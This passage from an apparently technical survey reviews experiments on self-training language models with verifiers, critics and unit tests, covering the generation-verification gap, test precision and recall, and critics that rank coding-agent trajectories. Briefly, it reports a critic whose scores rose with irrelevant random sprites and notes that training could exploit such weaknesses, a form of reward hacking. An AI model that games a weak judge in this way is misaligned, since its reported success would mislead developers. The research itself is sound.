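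When several solutions to a question passed the judge, Lee and Liang normally trained on only the first (the one-per-prompt rule). In mathematics, with n = 8 and v = 5, training on every accepted solution instead reduced the average gain from 8.4 points to 4.9.

They suggest three possible reasons: the extra solutions may be redundant, questions with many accepted solutions may get too much weight, and some of the extra solutions may be poor ones that the judge accepted by mistake. The third reason is hard to reconcile with the design, because the first accepted solution to a question should be no better on average than the rest. Dropping the rest would raise average quality only if questions with many accepted solutions had worse solutions, but those are usually the easier questions.

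A more plausible explanation is that easy questions got too much weight, and Singh and colleagues capped the number of solutions per problem to prevent this. A run that kept every accepted solution but gave each question the same total weight would test this explanation. The runs also differed in how often the model saw each example, because the same training recipe made more passes through the smaller set.

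This result compares one training run on each side, in one subject. The two models were only 1 point apart on HMMT, so nearly all the difference came from AIME 2026, where the first-accepted run did unusually well. The same rule also did better on the validation tests, but by a smaller margin, 5.0 points to 2.7. The result is a good reason to try one solution per question, but it doesn't show whether a critic could choose a better solution than the first accepted one, because no run ranked the accepted solutions.

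### Why unfiltered training can also help

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found large programming gains without any judge. They had each of six models write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned each model on its remaining solutions. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent competition problems.

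| Model | Temperature when sampling the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% | 74.4% |

Temperature controls the randomness of sampling. At temperature $T$, a model picks each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the token's ordinary probability, so temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more common. Most of the runs also truncated sampling, allowing only the most probable tokens at each step.

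These settings matter because a model that trains on its own ordinary samples has nothing to learn from them on average. At temperature 1 with no truncation, the expected update at the start of training is

$$\sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Any systematic gain must therefore come from the way temperature and truncation change the samples. If $K_\theta$ is the total probability the model gives to the tokens that truncation allows, the training loss at each step splits into

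$$-\log K_\theta + (\text{mismatch among the allowed tokens}).$$

Minimising the first term moves probability away from every token that truncation excluded.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps because programs contain two kinds of position. At a "lock", such as a value that the syntax and context determine, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several tokens lead to workable solutions. A low temperature limits wrong tokens at locks but explores too little at forks, while a high temperature explores more at forks but lets in more wrong tokens at locks. Training can reduce wrong tokens at locks while leaving several options open at forks. In their toy example, the probability of the right token at a lock rises from 0.75 to 0.948, so the chance of getting three locks in a row right rises from 42% to 85%.

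To test whether the gain came from correct programs, they sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many turned into gibberish partway through. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%. This is strong evidence that a model can improve without learning from correct solutions, although the improvement was less than half the gain from the usual settings.

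The conflict with *Self-Verified Distillation* is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The Qwen3-4B model in that paper writes long reasoning before answering, so the fair comparison is with the thinking models, which gained least. Even the closest pair of runs differed in several ways.

| | *Self-Verified Distillation*, unfiltered | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
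| Temperature for training samples | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |
| Training | 4,000 steps of 64 examples | 300 steps of 32 examples |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v5 | −2.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v6 | −1.1 points | +3.3 points |

Part of the gap comes from evaluation, because Zhang and colleagues used different sampling settings for the trained and untrained models. When they chose the best temperature for each untrained model, the gain for Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 3.3 points to 2.2. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, it fell from 12.9 to 11.8, so tuning the temperature can't replace the training.

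The lower sampling temperature may also have contributed, because it narrows the choice at forks as well as locks. It can't be the whole explanation, since Llama gained at 0.8 with stricter truncation. The amount of training is another likely cause. If the unfiltered set held one solution per question, 4,000 steps would have covered the 9,168 programming questions about 28 times, at four times the learning rate. The argument that the average update is zero applies only at the start of training and to fresh samples. Repeated passes teach the model those particular solutions, including their mistakes, so filtering them should matter more. Neither team tried the other's settings, which would test this directly.

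Some of the improvement after self-training can come from the sampling settings alone, so a model trained on a critic's selections should be compared with one trained on unfiltered outputs sampled in the same way. The comparison should also include tests from other subjects. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got better at competitive programming but fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, while the two 30-billion-parameter models changed little outside programming.

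### The generation-verification gap

How much a judge can improve the data depends on how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this before any training takes place. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a generator $f$, and $J(f_g)$ the accuracy of its outputs after a judge $g$ has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

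$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

In their example, three of five answers to a question are right, so accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts three answers, two of which are right, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7%, and the gap is 6.7 points.

For a single question on which a share $a$ of outputs is right, the gap follows from the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, the $\phi$ and $\psi$ of the earlier theory of imperfect filters:

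$$\text{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)(\phi-\psi)}{a\phi+(1-a)\psi}.$$

The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If half the outputs are correct, filtering with this judge raises the correct share by 25 points, but if 90% are correct, it raises the share by only 6.4 points. If 5% are correct, the share rises by 8.6 points, but more than 86% of the accepted outputs are still wrong.

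Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models released in 2023 and 2024 that had not had any instruction training. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. The gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute, provided the judge wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. The table pairs Qwen-2 models of different sizes on GSM8K and gives the gap in points.

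| Generator | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger judges improved the data from every generator, but output from larger generators was harder to judge, and the smallest judge made the two largest generators' data worse. When each model judged its own output, the gap stayed below 3 points, so a developer with a stronger model would usually get cleaner data by using it as the judge.

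The task matters as much as the model's size. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time but had a gap of only 0.3 points, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4 × 4 sudoku, the same model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing on sudoku, apparently because they couldn't check a finished grid, even though that is much easier than filling one in.

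Other findings are also relevant to the experiments with Qwen3. Keeping only answers that several different judging methods accepted usually widened the gap, which supports combining different checks, as the three-stage judge does. After one round of training, some models improved by more than the gap could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds.

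### Using agreement in place of a key

A developer can also compare a model's answers with one another, usually by keeping the solutions that reach the most frequent final answer. Training on these solutions helps when that answer is right but reinforces the mistake when it is wrong. This method requires short final answers that a program can compare.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, use agreement between answers first to keep problems and then to remove them. Their model writes its own problems and answers from topic names. It then solves each problem again from scratch, both as written and reworded, and drops the problem if either new answer differs from the original. Next, a "consensus gate" removes problems that the model being trained already answers the same way every time, because it would learn little from them.

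On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller of the two models scored 37.5% before training. It scored 42.7% after training on unfiltered problems, 45.4% with the agreement check, and 47.7% with the gate. About half of the total gain came without any filter.

Sick and colleagues' training method also tolerates errors better than ordinary fine-tuning. One copy of the model receives the generated answer as a hint, and the copy under training learns to match its token probabilities without the hint. When they turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with this method and by 5.7 points with fine-tuning on the answers. But checking for agreement can't catch errors that the model makes consistently, and they acknowledge that these still enter the training data.

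### Teaching a judge with reference solutions

Catching consistent errors requires information from outside the model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found with three small Qwen2.5 models that training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably make it better at judging solutions. After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions went from 45.6% to 46.0%. Training it to judge its own solutions, with labels from known answers, raised that accuracy to 62.3% and made it about as good at solving problems as training on problem-solving did.

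Checking a solution against a known answer can show that it is wrong, but not where the mistake is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses full reference solutions to locate the mistake. A model that can't find a mistake on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution, because it no longer has to solve the problem.

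The teacher and the student are both copies of Qwen3-8B. The teacher sees the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and explains any error, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. A separate reward for correct verdicts uses the known answer. After training, the student judges new problems without a reference. When both accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained student accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct as those the untrained judge accepted.

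Wu and Raghunathan then used the judge to train the generator, but not to filter training data. The generator attempted a problem and revised its solution after feedback from the judge, and its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. They started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. On problems that the original Qwen3-8B had solved less than 20% of the time, its success rate on the first attempt rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no gain.

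An untrained judge was enough to produce most of this improvement. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator received feedback from an untrained judge, and to 31.2% with the trained one. The trained judge made more difference after 20 rounds of feedback and revision at test time, when success was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with the untrained judge.

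The method still needs reference solutions for the judge and known answers for the generator's reward. For tasks without an answer key, it is promising mainly because a developer could train the judge on problems with solutions and then use it to select data for these tasks. The higher precision suggests that this would work better than using an untrained self-judge, at least on similar problems, but the generator experiments didn't test it.

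## Training experiments in code and software agents

For code, unit tests can replace an answer key, but some wrong programs pass them. To keep such programs out of the training data, a developer can write stricter tests or have a critic judge the programs that pass. Several experiments have measured how much each kind of verifier error harms the trained model, and their results help to estimate how much either remedy would help.

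### A strict and a lenient check on generated games

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games for Godot, an open-source game engine. Each prompt is a one-paragraph brief from GameCraft-Bench, a set of 140 tasks in 15 families, such as platformers and strategy games. A game consists of a configuration file, scene files and scripts that refer to one another. One script that fails to parse can stop the game from running.

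The team first fine-tuned the model on 111 reference games from ten families. In each round of self-training, the generator wrote eight new games for the brief of each reference game. A strict check ran each new game briefly without a display and rejected it if the engine reported an error in parsing, loading or finding files. The team kept at most two passing games per brief, added them to the training set and retrained from the original Qwen3-14B. They tested each generator on 25 briefs from four other families.

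| Generator | Games that launch cleanly | Briefs with a clean launch in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8% | 84% |
| Strict check, round 1 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Strict check, round 2 | 30.9% | 100% |
| Strict check, round 3 | 42.2% | 100% |
| Lenient check, round 1 | 8.6% | 84% |
| Copies of reference games, round 1 | 5.6% | 84% |

The lenient check only opened and closed each project, ignoring script errors. It passed almost every game, so 54 of the 67 games it added to the training set were broken. The strict check also added 67 games in its first round, so the gain disappeared under the lenient check because of the check itself, not the amount of data. Adding 67 copies of reference games made the generator worse, which rules out extra training as the explanation for the strict check's gain. Eight games that had passed the strict check were enough to raise clean launches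 to 11.3%.

A game can launch without implementing its brief, so a separate judge, not used in training, read each brief and the game's scripts. Over the three rounds, the number of games that both launched and implemented the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts. Launches rose faster, so the share of launching games that matched their brief fell from about 57% to about 34%. By this standard, the strict check became less precise as the generator improved. The team also wrote one tiny project with a few moving objects and submitted it for all 25 briefs. It launched cleanly, but the judge found that it matched none of them. The strict check therefore accepted many games that a critic comparing games with their briefs might have removed.

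The benchmark's critic illustrates the risk of that remedy. The critic, a GPT-5.5 model, views the running game and scores several qualities, including the art. In a separate experiment with a game-building agent, Zhou and colleagues replaced plain coloured rectangles with sprites (small character and object images) and left the game's code unchanged. The art score rose to 1.8 times its earlier value. Some increase was justified because the art had improved, but sprites chosen at random raised the score as much as sprites chosen to suit the game. The critic was also very consistent when it scored the same image repeatedly, so consistency is poor evidence that a critic measures the right thing.

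The team found a weakness that training could exploit, but they did not test this by training a generator on this judge's scores. A launch check would not prevent such exploitation, because a game with irrelevant sprites still launches.

### The price of wrong programs and of lost correct ones

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm from verifier errors more precisely on APPS, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 sample solutions to introductory problems, it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems in one attempt. The model then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems, and for 527 of these problems at least one program passed every test.

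They built three training sets of 1,300 programs each from these outputs. Training on programs that passed every test raised pass@1 to 25.5%. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, raised it to 22.5%. Training on any valid programs that failed at least one test left it at 20.3% and lowered pass@8 from 41.5% to 38.3%. A realistic lenient check would do better than the last two sets did, because it would also accept programs that pass every test. When the team accepted every program that passed at least half the tests, the trained model was only 0.98 points behind the one trained with the strict check.

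The next experiment varied precision directly by replacing some of the passing programs with failing ones for the same problems, keeping the total at 1,300. The table shows average gains over 23 training runs, alongside what the gains would be if they were exactly proportional to precision.

| Share of training programs that pass every test | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
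| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.46 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Each 10-point increase in precision raised pass@1 by about 0.7 points. The generator still improved when three quarters of its training programs were wrong, so there was no sign of the breakdown point that Feng and colleagues place at one half. Their theory assumes that all wrong answers are identical, which isn't true of programs.

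A verifier can also reject correct programs. To compare this error with accepting wrong ones, the team sampled 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs, keeping the number per problem the same across sets. For some sets, they hid a share of the correct programs and replaced them with other correct programs for the same problem. In another set, a quarter of the programs were wrong.

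| Error in the verifier | Change in pass@1 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hides three quarters of the correct programs | −0.03 | −0.74 to +0.63 |
| Fills a quarter of the places with wrong programs | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| Half as many wrong programs, plus some hidden correct ones | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

Low recall did no measurable harm because the generator had produced many other correct programs for these problems. The result doesn't extend to a problem with only one correct program among 48 attempts, because hiding that program removes the problem from training.

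Wrong programs did harm beyond displacing correct ones. In a repeat of the experiment, a model trained on only the 708 correct programs scored 0.91 points lower than one trained on the full correct set, though this difference was uncertain. Adding the 236 wrong programs increased the loss to 2.17 points. Replacing those wrong programs with copies of correct ones caused no measurable loss.

The benefit of extra sampling also depended on the verifier. With the size of the training set fixed, drawing 32 programs per problem instead of eight added 1.62 points with the strict check. With the partial check, which accepted programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, it added 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. The strict check with eight samples beat the partial check with 32 by 1.78 points. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem with lenient checks, because the partial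 check excluded every fully passing program.

None of these runs used a critic to choose training programs, so any conclusion about critics is an inference. A critic that removes false positives should improve the trained model, even if it also discards many correct programs, as long as each problem keeps some. The critic in Strozzi's domain could have raised precision from 57% to 73%, which would add about 1.2 points if the APPS rate held there. A critic that only ranks correct survivors can do little to improve correctness, but it could still help by choosing the ones most useful for training. The experiment can't rule this out, because the team hid correct programs without regard to how useful they were for training.

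### Why lost correct programs matter more in reinforcement learning

If the verifier rejects a correct program, fine-tuning on filtered outputs just leaves that program out of the training set. On-policy reinforcement learning, in which the current generator learns from scores on its own new outputs, instead gives the program a low reward, which makes the generator less likely to produce it.

GRPO, the method Zhou and colleagues used for this comparison, compares each output with others for the same prompt. If output $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

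$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and outputs with negative advantages less probable. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. An accurate verifier gives them all a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the verifier wrongly rejects two, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get 0.58, so the generator learns to avoid two correct programs.

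Wrongly accepting programs can't change the rewards in a group where every program is correct. With an accurate verifier, 48.8% of groups had identical rewards and produced no learning signal. That share fell to 36.7% when the verifier accepted a quarter of wrong programs, and to 14.1% when it rejected a quarter of correct ones. Rejecting correct programs therefore produced more training updates, but many pushed the model in the wrong direction. Scored by the accurate verifier, outputs averaged 0.608 in runs with wrongly rejected programs, 0.629 in runs with wrongly accepted ones, and 0.696 in runs with no verifier errors.

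The two faulty verifiers were equally good by a common measure, the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. An earlier theoretical analysis predicted that this difference alone determines how training drifts towards wrong reasoning. The training signals clearly differed in all eight runs, but the effect on new problems is less certain. Models whose verifier rejected correct programs (false negatives) did 1.90 points worse than models whose verifier accepted wrong ones (false positives), with an interval from 5.08 points worse to 0.96 better. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that false negatives stop being harmless once the verifier supplies rewards.

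### How accurate the tests are

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrong program that random tests often miss. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and the program walks each path separately. It usually finishes in time on random trees because they are shallow, but it takes far too long on a tree that forms one long chain.

The method has a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including large inputs and ones designed to defeat plausible wrong solutions. Human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The table compares these tests with those of TACO, an existing data set, on programs written by two models. The correct verdicts come from official tests or the websites that host the problems.

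| Programs and problems | TACO: precision | TACO: recall | New tests: precision | New tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, easiest | 96.4% | 79.5% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest | 17.8% | 90.0% | 55.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, easiest | 99.8% | 76.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, hardest | 63.3% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 96.4% |

On the hardest problems, more than four fifths of the smaller model's programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong. The new tests improved precision there without lowering recall, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between the two. Many programs that pass the new tests are still wrong, so a critic could still help on these problems, where it is most useful. However, the method needs existing correct solutions, which new problems may not have.

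He and colleagues also report that 60% of programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. The figure may be lower for the introductory problems, but the 100% precision in the APPS experiments is measured only against those tests. The training labels and the final scores probably both count some wrong programs as correct.

One experiment tested the effect on self-training by sampling five solutions to each problem from Qwen3-4B and selecting 4,989 problems that had both passing and failing solutions. Training used one solution per problem, and the test set was 105 competition problems.

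| Training solutions | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Passing solutions were the best training data, but training on them still lowered pass@1, the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt. The random set, which contained some correct programs, had a lower pass@1 than the all-failing set, so differences of a point or two here mean little. In reinforcement learning starting from the same model, the better tests gave a pass@1 of 39.4% and a pass@10 of 64.8%, compared with 37.0% and 57.1% for the TACO tests.

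### When strict tests discard useful data

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found cases in which stricter filtering made training data worse. Language models, mostly DeepSeek-V3, wrote the problems, programs and tests, and the student was a separate 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Most comparisons used 70,000 synthetic programs, and all results are averages over three training runs.

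Tests that targeted edge cases and neglected parts of a sample solution improved the student by 3 points over basic tests, and tests designed to make at least one candidate solution fail added another point. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one also added 3 points, but requiring three or four reduced performance. The longer test suites removed hard problems more often than easy ones. In a separate experiment, a training mixture with more hard problems beat one with more easy problems by 6 points, even though programs had to pass only 60% of their tests.

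Accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test. On a benchmark of difficult problems, however, lowering the requirement to 70% raised the score by about a point with the edge-case tests but reduced it by half a point with the basic tests. The basic tests already let too many wrong programs through, and the lower requirement let in more.

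These results seem to conflict with the APPS experiments, where nearly correct programs were much worse training data than passing ones. Test quality is one reason for the difference. Gureja and colleagues had programmers examine the basic tests for 300 programs, and 49% of the programs that had failed those tests passed tests written by junior experts. Failing a basic test was therefore weak evidence that a program was wrong, so accepting some failing programs could add correct ones to the training set.

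The other reason is that the two teams lost correct programs in different ways. Zhou and colleagues replaced each hidden program with another correct program for the same problem, while the stricter tests in the Cohere experiments removed whole problems, especially hard ones. Low recall can be harmless when another correct program fills the gap, but harmful when the whole problem is lost. Correctness also mattered when Gureja and colleagues kept the problems fixed. A student trained on programs that passed an average of 85% of their tests scored 3 points higher than one trained on programs that passed an average of 5%.

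For a developer with reliable tests, the APPS results favour keeping the tests strict and sampling more often on hard problems. If the tests are often wrong, repairing them or accepting some failing solutions makes more sense than adding more similar tests.

Strict filtering can still help on hard tasks if enough good data remain. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt working environments from records of earlier agent sessions and had a teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve new tasks in them. Another agent wrote tests for each task, and the team trained Qwen3.5-27B on the teacher's attempts. On tasks within one codebase, about 72% of the attempts passed, and filtering changed the student's score from 56.0% to 56.4%. On harder tasks that needed information from a second codebase, 49% passed, and filtering raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4% with half as much data.

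We would expect this pattern if wrong examples hurt training, because the harder tasks had more of them to remove. But the 2.2-point gain is about as large as the variation between evaluation runs, so the difference between the two kinds of task is suggestive at best.

### Critics that choose training data for software agents

Gureja and colleagues also compared stricter tests with critics. They asked GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick one correct program per problem from several attempts, without running any code. Students trained on either model's choices did about as well as a student trained on programs that passed the edge-case tests, and better than one trained with the basic tests. Each critic's selection overlapped with the edge-case tests' selection by only about a third. The tests and critics may therefore catch different errors, but this experiment didn't combine them.

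A software agent's trajectory is the full record of the files it read, the commands it ran, the edits it made and its reasoning in between. Developers usually keep a trajectory for training if the final change to the code passes the tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that a model trained on a trajectory learns to imitate every response in it, including any pointless searches or invented reasoning, even when the final change passes.

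Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, tested whether quality differences among successful trajectories matter by ranking only trajectories that had passed, all from a teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. In one example, two attempts at the same task both succeeded, but one took 36 steps and the other took 73, with many interrupted commands.

The structural score is a fixed formula, not a learned critic. It checks, among other things, whether the agent gradually works on fewer files, whether its actions match its stated intentions, and whether it tries something different after an error. For comparison, GPT-4o ranked the same trajectories. Qwen3-Coder-30B was trained on 1,024 trajectories per method and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

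| Passing trajectories used for training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Lowest structural scores | 21.8% |
| Highest structural scores | 27.6% |
| High structural scores, same lengths as the random set | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o's choices | 28.4% |

This comparison between a critic's choices and random choices, both made from outputs that passed the verifier, is missing from the APPS experiments. GPT-4o's choices gained 3.6 points, or 18 issues, over random ones. The structural score does not measure whether the final code is correct, so much of the benefit of ranking may come from how the agent worked. The inference that ranking correct outputs gains little is therefore safer for short programs than for long trajectories.

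The evidence is still limited because Li and colleagues trained each model only once. Removing the part of the score that compares intentions with actions reduced the result to 23.0%, below random selection, which suggests that either the formula is fragile or the results are noisy. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found that two evaluations of the same trained agent on SWE-bench Verified could differ by as much as 4.8 points.

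Slinko and colleagues used a critic to choose individual steps instead of whole trajectories. They started with 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from a teacher. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each step of the failed ones as good, unnecessary or harmful, without access to the test result. The training loss gives step $t$ a weight $w_t$ of 0 if it is harmful and 1 otherwise:

$$-\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{everything before step } t),$$

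where $a_t$ is the agent's action. A harmful step stays in the context of later steps, so the student can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.0% |
| Successful and failed trajectories, all steps | 28.5% |
| Successful trajectories only | 30.9% |
| Successful, plus failed without harmful steps | 32.2% |
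| Both kinds without harmful steps | 29.4% |

The team evaluated each trained model seven times. The better run scored 1.3 points higher than the run trained on successful trajectories alone (interval 0.4 to 2.3 points), but it also had twice as many trajectories. Without the critic, adding the failed trajectories reduced performance.

On 444 human-labelled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors probably matter more in successful trajectories, which contain fewer harmful steps, and this may be why applying the critic to them made the student worse. A critic can therefore be accurate enough to help recover useful parts of failed attempts but not to edit successful ones.

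All these selectors chose from a teacher's trajectories. Training on only the failed ones still raised the student's score from 7.0% to about 28%, presumably because the student learned to use the tools from them. An agent that learns from its own trajectories already has most of those skills, so critics need separate tests in self-training.

### Critics that give rewards or choose answers

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to predict from a coding agent's full trajectory whether the result would pass the tests, but did not use it to choose fine-tuning data. One use was choosing among 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, which raised the share solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one Qwen agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one.

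They then used the critic as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent under training produced its own trajectories. With a critic score $s$ between 0 and 1, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1+s & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ -0.5+s & \text{if the agent did not finish,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A passing trajectory always gets at least as much reward as a failing one, so the critic mainly ranks trajectories with the same test result. The agent trained with this reward solved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% when it learned from tests alone. The gain can't be attributed entirely to ranking successes, because the critic also distinguished between failures, which are common early in training.

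Shum and colleagues also found that how well a critic selects answers is a poor predictor of how useful it is in training. Two early critics improved answer selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one supported steady reinforcement learning and the other caused it to collapse. The critic that caused the collapse was worse overall at separating successful from failed trajectories, and its scores were much less accurate as probabilities of success. Answer selection depends only on which candidate scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. By the same reasoning, accurate scores matter more to a developer who keeps all trajectories above a fixed score than to one who keeps the best trajectory for each task.

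Critics can also advise an agent while it works. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics raised the issue-solving rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The critics did not select training data or supply rewards for the agents.

For tasks without tests, a critic would have to replace the verifier. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic to judge, with an explanation, whether a trajectory had succeeded, using another model's trajectories and their test results. They measured only the accuracy of its judgements and left its use as a reward to future work. Accuracy was 57% before training, 66% after fine-tuning on explained examples and 78% after reinforcement learning. Answering "success" every time would also have scored 66%, because two thirds of the test trajectories had succeeded.

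The final critic correctly identified 64% of failed trajectories and 85% of successful ones. Keeping only the trajectories it accepted would raise the share of successes from 66% to 82%. On trajectories from R2E-Gym, one of the three task collections, the increase would be smaller, from 68% to 75%.

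## Whether selected data extends what the model can solve

Most of the experiments so far measured how often a trained model succeeds in one attempt. That score can rise because the model becomes more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or because it learns to solve problems it could not solve before. To distinguish these, researchers compare the trained model with the model it started from (the base model) at both small and large k, where k is the number of attempts allowed per problem.

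Pass@k at small k mostly measures reliability. At large k even an unreliable model has had many chances, so the score comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. A trained model that scores higher than its base model at small k but lower at large k has concentrated its probability on solutions the base model could already find and made some others rarer. Strozzi's generator fell behind its base model between 8 and 64 attempts.

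### What a zero means

A model that fails a problem in all k attempts may still be able to solve it. At the 95% confidence level, 32 straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 9%, and 1,024 straight failures with a rate as high as about 0.3%.

A generator that fails a task in 32 attempts may still be able to solve it, as the video-game experiment in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* shows. For four of the 25 test briefs, the generator wrote no game that launched cleanly in 32 attempts before self-training. After three rounds, it got 17, 25, 6 and 8 clean launches on those briefs, again in 32 attempts each. The team then drew 512 fresh attempts per brief from the earlier generator and got 15, 23, 3 and 5 clean launches, so it could already write these games. Self-training had made them much easier to find. One attempt from the later generator was as likely to produce a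 clean launch as 25 to 35 attempts from the earlier one.

Any finite k gives only a lower bound on reach, because further attempts can add solved problems but not remove them. The comparison can therefore refute a claim of new ability but can't fully prove one. The retrained generator would also solve more tasks with more attempts, so the original generator's lead at 64 attempts could shrink. Strozzi's claim that the true lead must be at least that large therefore doesn't follow.

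### Crossovers after reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Like self-training, this method trains the model on its own checked outputs.

The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that another team had trained with GRPO. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompts and sampling settings, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems on all six benchmarks, but the base models solved more once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.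 The pattern was the same for programming and visual mathematics problems.

Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves to see how the loss develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
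|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

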